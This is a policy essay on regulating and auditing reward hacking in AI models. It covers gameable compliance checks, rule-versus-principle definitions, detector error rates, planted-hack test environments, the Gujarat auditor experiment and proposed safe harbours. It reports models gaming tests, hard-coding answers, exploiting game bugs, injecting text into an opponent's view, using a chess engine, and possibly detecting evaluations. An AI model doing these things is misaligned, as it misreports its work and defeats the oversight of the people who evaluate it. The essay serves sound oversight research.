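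A company can meet a requirement to use a detector while catching few hacks. Suppose its agent completes 10,000 runs a month, 2,000 of which are hacks, and the company checks 2% of the runs with a detector that has a sensitivity of 0.3. It will check 200 runs containing about 40 hacks, and flag about 12 of them. If nobody acts on those 12, the company has met the requirement at very little cost. A regulator would need to know how many runs the detector covers, its sensitivity as measured by someone who also searched unflagged runs, and what happened after each alert. Blocking flagged runs would protect some customers even if the model kept hacking at the same rate, so the company should report separately how often the model hacks and how often a hack reaches a customer.

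Staff training is further removed from the model's behaviour, since employees can all pass a quiz on reward hacking and then go back to building tasks with the same loopholes. Closing loopholes sharply reduced exploits in Thaman's tests, though, so engineers who learned to build more secure tasks might well reduce reward hacking. The company can't tell from attendance records whether training has worked, but it could test this by training a randomly chosen half of its teams first and comparing how many exploitable loopholes the two groups leave in their tasks. It would then need to check that models trained on the better tasks cheat less on tasks from elsewhere.

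The annual review can make the other four items look more effective than they are. A reviewer who confirms that the policy, officer, detector and training all exist can truthfully report that the company's system is complete. This is what Power meant by auditing the system of control. A yearly review may also be too slow, since OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months. To assess results, the reviewer would have to choose tasks the company had not seen, run the current and previous models on them, and examine some of the unflagged runs. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could either assess results in this way or only confirm that the items exist.

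### The case for process rules

The simplest argument for a checklist is that people can agree on whether a company has met it. Two inspectors will nearly always agree on whether a company has a named officer, whereas Gabor and colleagues' AI judges disagreed on how many of the same runs were reward hacks. A company can also plan for a rule it understands, and a small regulator can enforce it.

Process rules are also useful when nobody can measure the outcome yet. A dangerous kind of hack might occur once in 100,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need a perfect detector and about 300,000 independent runs with no cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that. Long before anyone had that evidence, a regulator could sensibly require the developer to keep logs and be able to stop the model.

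A limit on the reported rate of reward hacking can discourage developers from looking for it, because a more sensitive detector raises the reported rate even when the model hasn't changed. A rule that only requires a good detector doesn't have this effect. Langevoort notes a similar worry in corporate law, where strict liability may make companies afraid of what their own compliance work will uncover.

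Weak penalties are another argument for requiring companies to police themselves. Langevoort points out that companies can often expect penalties lower than the harm they cause, and cites an estimate that penalties for foreign bribery were nine times too low, given how rarely the authorities detect it. If a government can't raise the penalties or catch more offenders, self-policing may be the best available alternative.

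These arguments are weaker for the kinds of reward hacking that evaluators can already measure, such as hard-coded answers on a fixed set of tasks. They also support requiring the five items more strongly than they support treating them as a defence. Krawiec mainly objects to the legal protection that companies get for having a programme. A regulator could require all five items and still hold a developer responsible for a model that cheats in 20% of its runs.

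## Rules and audits that are harder to game

A regulator that wants to hold a developer responsible for how often its model cheats needs a definition that is hard to narrow and a measurement that the developer doesn't control. No regulator is known to have tried either for reward hacking. Most of the evidence for the available remedies comes from tax law, pollution control and experiments on AI models. Every remedy also gives developers something new to game.

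### Principles in place of precise rules

A legislature can make a definition harder to narrow by writing a broad principle instead of a precise rule. According to a UK government paper, rules-based regulation relies on precise instructions with few exceptions, while goals-based regulation sets outcomes or principles and gives firms more freedom in how to meet them. For example, a rule might require developers to report every run in which a model alters a test file, while a principle might require them to report every run in which it gets credit for work it hasn't done. If a model hard-codes its answers without altering a test file, the developer would have to report the run under the principle but not under the rule.

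In a 2002 article on rules and principles, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite disputed the common assumption among lawyers that precise rules are more predictable. He argued that they give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and little money depends on it. When the conduct is complex and changing and the sums are large, firms search the rules for gaps, legislators fill each gap with another rule, and eventually nobody can be sure what the law as a whole requires. For such cases he recommended a binding principle, with detailed rules under it as non-binding guidance. Reward hacking changes with each generation of models and developers have a lot of revenue at stake, so his argument supports using a principle here.

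Part of Braithwaite's evidence came from nursing homes. He and his colleagues found that Australian inspectors, who used 31 broad standards, reached more consistent verdicts than American inspectors, who had hundreds of detailed rules. American inspectors couldn't check every rule, so their verdicts depended on which ones they chose. The two countries' inspections differed in other ways too, and nursing homes have fewer lawyers than AI companies. Braithwaite had already written about large companies in *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* (1982), observing that powerful actors "consistently exploit the complexities of the law" to evade its spirit.

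The debate over whether tax law should rely more on principles goes back to at least 1996 (see the works cited in Black, 2008). In 2013 the UK compromised by keeping its detailed tax rules and adding a general anti-abuse rule, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that complies with the letter of those rules. The authority has to show that a tax advantage was one of the arrangement's main purposes, and that entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

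The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers because the rule doesn't apply if a reasonable person could think the arrangement reasonable, even if the authority disagrees. Circumstances relevant to this test include whether the result fits the policy behind the tax rules, whether the arrangement has contrived steps, and whether its purpose is to exploit a shortcoming in the law. The authority must also consult an independent panel before it acts.

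In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel concluded that a scheme for rewarding employees in gold bullion was not a reasonable course of action. The scheme resembled earlier ones in which financial firms paid salaries in shares and then in fine wine. Parliament had to outlaw each substitute by name under the older approach, but the general rule let the panel consider the purpose of paying in gold.

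This shows that a principle can catch a scheme its drafters hadn't foreseen. It's harder to say how much avoidance the rule has prevented, because the government introduced other measures at about the same time, including a power to demand disputed tax in advance.

The most common objection to principles is that they don't give fair notice. Precise rules tell firms in advance what they can and can't do, according to the UK government paper. A related worry is unpredictable enforcement. Regulatory Toolkit's *Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation* defines certainty as the ability to predict how agencies will apply and enforce a regulation, and likens a total lack of it to arbitrary power. For example, a developer might exclude heuristic programs in good faith, as Gabor and colleagues did, and learn two years later that the regulator disagreed.

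Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argues that the case for rules based on certainty and predictability is often overstated, and focuses on how rules allocate power. That allocation seems to matter most for reward hacking. Under SB 53's deception clause, the developer is the first to decide whether a case counts. A broad principle would make it easier for a regulator to overrule the developer, which is an improvement only if the regulator is competent and fair. An official could use the same discretion to harass one company or excuse another.

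The British safeguards partly answer these objections. The tax authority bears the burden of proof, the panel consists of outsiders, and published guidance gives worked examples. Notice also matters less when the consequences of a mistake are milder. A developer can tolerate more uncertainty if an honest misreading usually means publishing a corrected rate than if it means a fine.

Developers could still game a principle. Under the British rule, following established practice that the authority has accepted is a sign that an arrangement is not abusive. If every developer excluded heuristic programs and the regulator never objected, the exclusion would become hard to challenge. A principle also needs officials with enough expertise and information to dispute companies' interpretations. Without them, firms can adopt the least demanding interpretation and wait to see whether anyone objects.

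### A sample definition

A definition can combine a principle with examples:

> Reward hacking occurs when a model gains or seeks credit on a measure without achieving what the person who set the task could reasonably be taken to want. Examples are altering a test, storing its expected answers, copying a solution that the model was supposed to work out, and presenting partial work as complete. Other conduct may also count. Conduct can still count even if no instruction forbade it, the model's intent is unknown, or the task contained an error.

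The examples give developers some notice. They would have what Schauer, writing about legal rules in general, calls "presumptive but non-conclusive force", so a listed act would count as reward hacking unless the developer could show that the person who set the task got what they wanted. The last sentence rules out three of the narrow clauses discussed earlier.

Heuristic programs, such as one that answers 0 for every large input, are a difficult case. Under the sample definition, an agent is reward hacking if it presents such a program as a finished solution, but not if it explains that the program's answers for large inputs are guesses, because the customer then receives an honest partial answer.

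That distinction seems sensible, but EvilGenie's published counts don't separate heuristic programs by what the agent said about them, so Claude Code's rate under this definition could be anywhere between 2.1% and 22.8%. Developers could also train a model to add "this program may not handle every input" to everything it writes. To prevent this, a regulator would have to accept only warnings to the customer that specify which inputs the program is likely to fail on.

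Ambiguous instructions can also leave reviewers disagreeing about what counts as reward hacking. In the chess experiment, GPT-6 Astra used an engine in a test of "your ability to play chess". A reasonable reader would probably think the examiner wanted to measure the model's own play, so all 20 games count as reward hacking, whatever Astra understood. None would count if the instructions had said to win by any available means, and reviewers would disagree if they had said only "play White and win".

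Such disagreements would continue under this definition, but they would be about the wording of the task, which outsiders can read, rather than the model's state of mind. The definition also gives developers a reason to write vague tasks, which make every case arguable. To discourage this, a regulator could require developers to report disputed cases separately. A developer that found 6 clear cases and 10 disputed ones in 200 runs would report a range of 3% to 8%.

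When a test is defective, whether the agent has hacked depends on what it does. Suppose the test expects the wrong output. An agent that hard-codes that output has hacked, because the customer wanted a program that works. An agent that writes a correct program, reports the faulty test and leaves it failing has not hacked. An agent that corrects the test and says so has done something on the list of examples, but the developer could rebut the presumption of hacking by showing that the customer got a working program and a better test. A reviewer has to read each run to tell these cases apart, which is slow, so a regulator would have to rely on samples.

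### Reporting more than one number

A regulator can require developers to publish reward hacking rates under several definitions side by side. A developer then has less to gain from trying different definitions, because it cannot publish only the lowest rate.

Roth and colleagues show how much a single number can leave out. They had twelve models play text games with access to a simulated file system, and counted four kinds of planted hack separately. A model could read a file containing the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's private instructions, or insert text into what its opponent saw. A definition limited to one of these kinds would cover only one of the table's four middle columns.

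| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the game | Reading opponent's instructions | Inserting text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

GPT-5.4's developer could truthfully publish a rate of 0% or 28%, depending on which column it reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of all twelve models for exploiting bugs and the highest for inserting text, so a ranking based on one column could put it first or last. The samples are small (GPT-5.4's 28% is probably 7 sessions out of 25), but the differences between columns are often too large to be due to chance.

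Developers can game this requirement by publishing twenty rates and advertising the best one, or by adding definitions that suit their model. The regulator would need to set the list of definitions, and choose which rate comes first, before anyone sees results.

Publishing detector error rates makes a lenient detector visible, provided that someone has searched the unflagged runs. Suppose a detector flags 400 of 10,000 runs. Reviewers read 100 of the flagged runs and confirm 95, which implies about 380 real hacks among the 400. They also read 600 of the 9,600 unflagged runs and find 12 hacks, or 2%, which implies about 192 more. The estimated true rate is then

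(380 + 192) / 10,000 ≈ 5.7%,

and the detector's sensitivity is about 380/572, or 66%. Finding only 12 missed hacks leaves some uncertainty, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.8% to 7.1%. That is still much more informative than a bare 4%, and it takes 700 careful readings.

The developer could make its detector look better by measuring sensitivity only on crude hacks it planted itself. The reviewers should therefore select runs at random, work independently of the team that built the detector, and repeat the review after each round of training.

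When a definition changes, the developer should apply both versions to the same runs. Suppose last year's model had a reward hacking rate of 12% under the old definition, and this year's has a rate of 5% under the new one. If last year's model has a rate of 7% under the new definition, then 5 points of the 7-point drop come from the definition and 2 from a change in behaviour. Reporting only the 12% and the 5% would have hidden this. A developer might still report the comparison only for a model that makes the effect of the new definition look small, so the rule should name the models in advance or cover all those on sale.

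### Tests held by someone else

All these reports depend on tasks the developer chose. An independent body could write the tasks, keep them secret and run them on every company's models. This would stop developers from choosing easy tasks or training on the exact tasks in the test.

But secrecy is hard to maintain. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally sends the tasks to the company's own servers, where the company could record them. Contracts can forbid this, and the body can retire tasks after use, but new tasks make results harder to compare from year to year. A model may also detect that it is being tested even if the tasks are new to it. And the body has to learn what ordinary work looks like, most likely from the developers.

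Environments with planted hacks reduce the dispute over detection. In Roth and colleagues' design, a layer of software sits between the agent and the game and examines every action. For each planted hack there is a function h, with

h(obs, a) = 1

if taking action a after seeing obs triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise. Running the check twice on the same record gives the same answer, which isn't guaranteed with an AI judge.

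Their experiments also suggest what an independent body should test. Across most models and games, hacking became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it for all five models in that experiment but didn't eliminate it. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under that pressure.

Session length mattered more. When models kept their memory over ten games of Wordle, three of the five models hacked, often only after several games, and a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. A developer that tests only short sessions could miss this. Longer sessions also raise the measured rate, because Roth and colleagues count a session as hacked if any game in it was. If a model had an independent 5% chance of hacking in each game, its rate over three-game sessions would be 1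 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

The method misses any hack that nobody planted, and it can show what an agent did but not whether that was reward hacking. It counts any reading of the hidden solution file, so an agent that opened the file but solved the puzzle without using it would be a false positive under many definitions. Games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi are also very different from commercial programming. Roth and colleagues have released their code, which helps other researchers but also lets developers train models to avoid these traps. A regulator would need private versions set in realistic work.

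### The Gujarat experiment

An outside evaluator helps less if it depends on the developer for its income. The experiment in India mentioned earlier gives the best evidence on this, because it changed how auditors got their work and pay, and measured their honesty and the pollution.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

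The system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. For most factories, a proper audit would have cost more than the roughly 24,000 rupees that factories paid on average, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings.

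The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly chose half the factories in each region for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
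3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
4. From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these back-checks.

The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the agencies also made unannounced checks at a random sample of these factories, so the researchers could measure how accurate ordinary audits were.

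Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, just as English ambulance trusts recorded suspiciously many response times just under eight minutes. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so a better choice of auditors can't explain the result.

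Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system about six months after the last audit. Most of the reduction came from the factories with the highest readings. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, and those factories now had reason to expect to be caught.

The researchers introduced all four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

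The closest equivalent for AI would be a public body that collects fees from all developers, assigns evaluators at random, and has another team repeat a fifth of the tests. If a repeat test always exposed gaming, the fine needed to stop it would fall from 1,200 units per gamed point to 300 in the earlier cost model.

Some of this would be harder with AI developers than it was in Gujarat. There are few leading developers and few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would draw from a small pool, and some evaluators would have worked for the company before. Evaluators may also interpret the same evidence of reward hacking differently, whereas laboratories can agree on what a pollutant reading means. If the auditor and the back-checker used the same lenient detector, both would miss most of the hacks, but their results would match and the auditor would earn its bonus for accuracy. The back-checker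 would need different methods, and the regulator would occasionally have to check the back-checker.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. They would see confidential material, including training processes and governance records, and could interview staff. An auditor with this access could learn which definitions of reward hacking a developer had tried and rejected, information that can't be obtained by testing a released model.

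The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The lowest level matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all advanced developers, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a serious audit in the next few years would therefore leave some room for a determined developer to mislead its auditor.

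Several of the recommendations address gaming directly. Auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria, and should protect those criteria against gaming. Today, they may have to validate the ones a company has picked. Audit findings should expire when their assumptions stop being true, for example because the developer has trained the model further. Companies should be able to correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

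To stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, the paper recommends standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also wants a non-profit body to accredit auditors and discipline bad ones, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies. It calls for urgently exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, which is less than the Gujarat experiment did. The Gujarat results are a reason to go further, since auditors paid by the factories had not been honest despite limits on repeat work and the threat of losing their certificates.

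Brundage and colleagues recognise that audits could turn into "a checkbox exercise", as one would expect from Power's work. A company could keep its auditors from reaching the training team by giving them too many documents, or choose the lowest level of assurance and advertise only that it had passed an audit. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to want someone else to write the accreditation rules, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could give an early indication of whether such rules work.

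### Culture and whistleblowers

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

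Robinson argued for looking "deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talking about culture. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing a company that sprints between launches and is too confident that it can solve problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields, and wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. He also called for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

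Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay in his newsletter, thezvi, is more pessimistic about rules than Robinson is. In his view, no reasonable rules can withstand people who are determined to game them. Robinson told Ezra Klein that government regulation is required, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. In another interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that AI companies need the redundancy of an airport or a nuclear plant, where one person's mistake isn't enough to cause a disaster, and that governments could make this an expectation.

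Using several detectors would help compensate for lenient ones, as long as they fail for different reasons. If one detector misses 30% of hacks and another misses 40%, and their errors are independent, only 12% of hacks get past both. If both look for the same crude signs, nearly 30% may get past both. Training a model against both detectors could leave mainly the hacks that neither detects.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release supports this. Joshua Achiam, who also works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism substantial and correct. Robinson's account is valuable because he oversaw the documents in which a rate of reward hacking would appear, but it is still one person's account. His published criticisms are about haste and lack of expertise, and they are not evidence that anyone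 at OpenAI manipulated a safety figure.

A good company culture could influence choices that no rule anticipates, such as whether a team looks at the results before it settles on a definition. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has a good culture or only describes one well. If a regulator scored culture through staff surveys or training records, companies would have another checklist to complete.

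Whistleblowers can tell outsiders what happened inside a company, including which definitions a team tried and rejected. They prompted the 2006 audit that found inaccurate ambulance response times. SB 53 already protects some staff who report dangers, but its protection is tied to catastrophic risk, so an employee who knows only that a rate of hard-coding is misleading might not qualify. A rule on reward hacking could explicitly protect such reports.

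Staff also need to know what they may disclose. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information. The dismissals may have been proper, but employees elsewhere who don't know what they can disclose may say nothing. A company could exploit this by keeping the choice of definition within a small team and writing little down. Whistleblowing also won't expose gaming that everyone involved mistakes for good measurement.

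### Protecting candid developers

Penalties for high reported rates of reward hacking create a problem for all of these remedies. Suppose two developers have models that hack in 20% of runs, and neither developer's detector flags runs without hacking. One detector catches 90% of the hacks, so its developer reports a rate of 18%. The other catches 20% of them, so its developer reports 4%. If the law penalises rates above 5%, it penalises only the developer with the better detector.

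The usual response is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from punishment if they meet certain conditions. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots who report an unintentional breach within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident. The authorities give up some fines to learn about errors they would otherwise have missed.

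Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practice and no gap in liability results. This would protect the people who examine a model, but a developer that publishes a high rate of reward hacking for its own model would need separate protection. A law could exempt the developer from penalties for that rate if it used an approved detector, reported promptly, disclosed its methods, and set a date for fixing the problem.

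A developer could game such an exemption too, by reporting a rate of 20% every year, promising improvements each time, and treating the report as permission to carry on. The protection should therefore end if the rate doesn't fall, and should never cover harm to customers or a false report. The exemption also wouldn't protect the developer's reputation, which may matter more to the developer than a fine.

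A regulator could also penalise the gap between the reward hacking rate a developer reports and the rate an independent auditor finds. If the auditor finds a rate of 20% for two developers, the one that reported 18% has a gap of 2 percentage points and the one that reported 4% has a gap of 16. This penalty alone would reward honest reporting but give neither developer a reason to make its model cheat less. A separate limit on the auditor's figure would give them that reason. Because the auditor would use the same detector for both, neither developer could meet the limit by looking less carefully for cheating.
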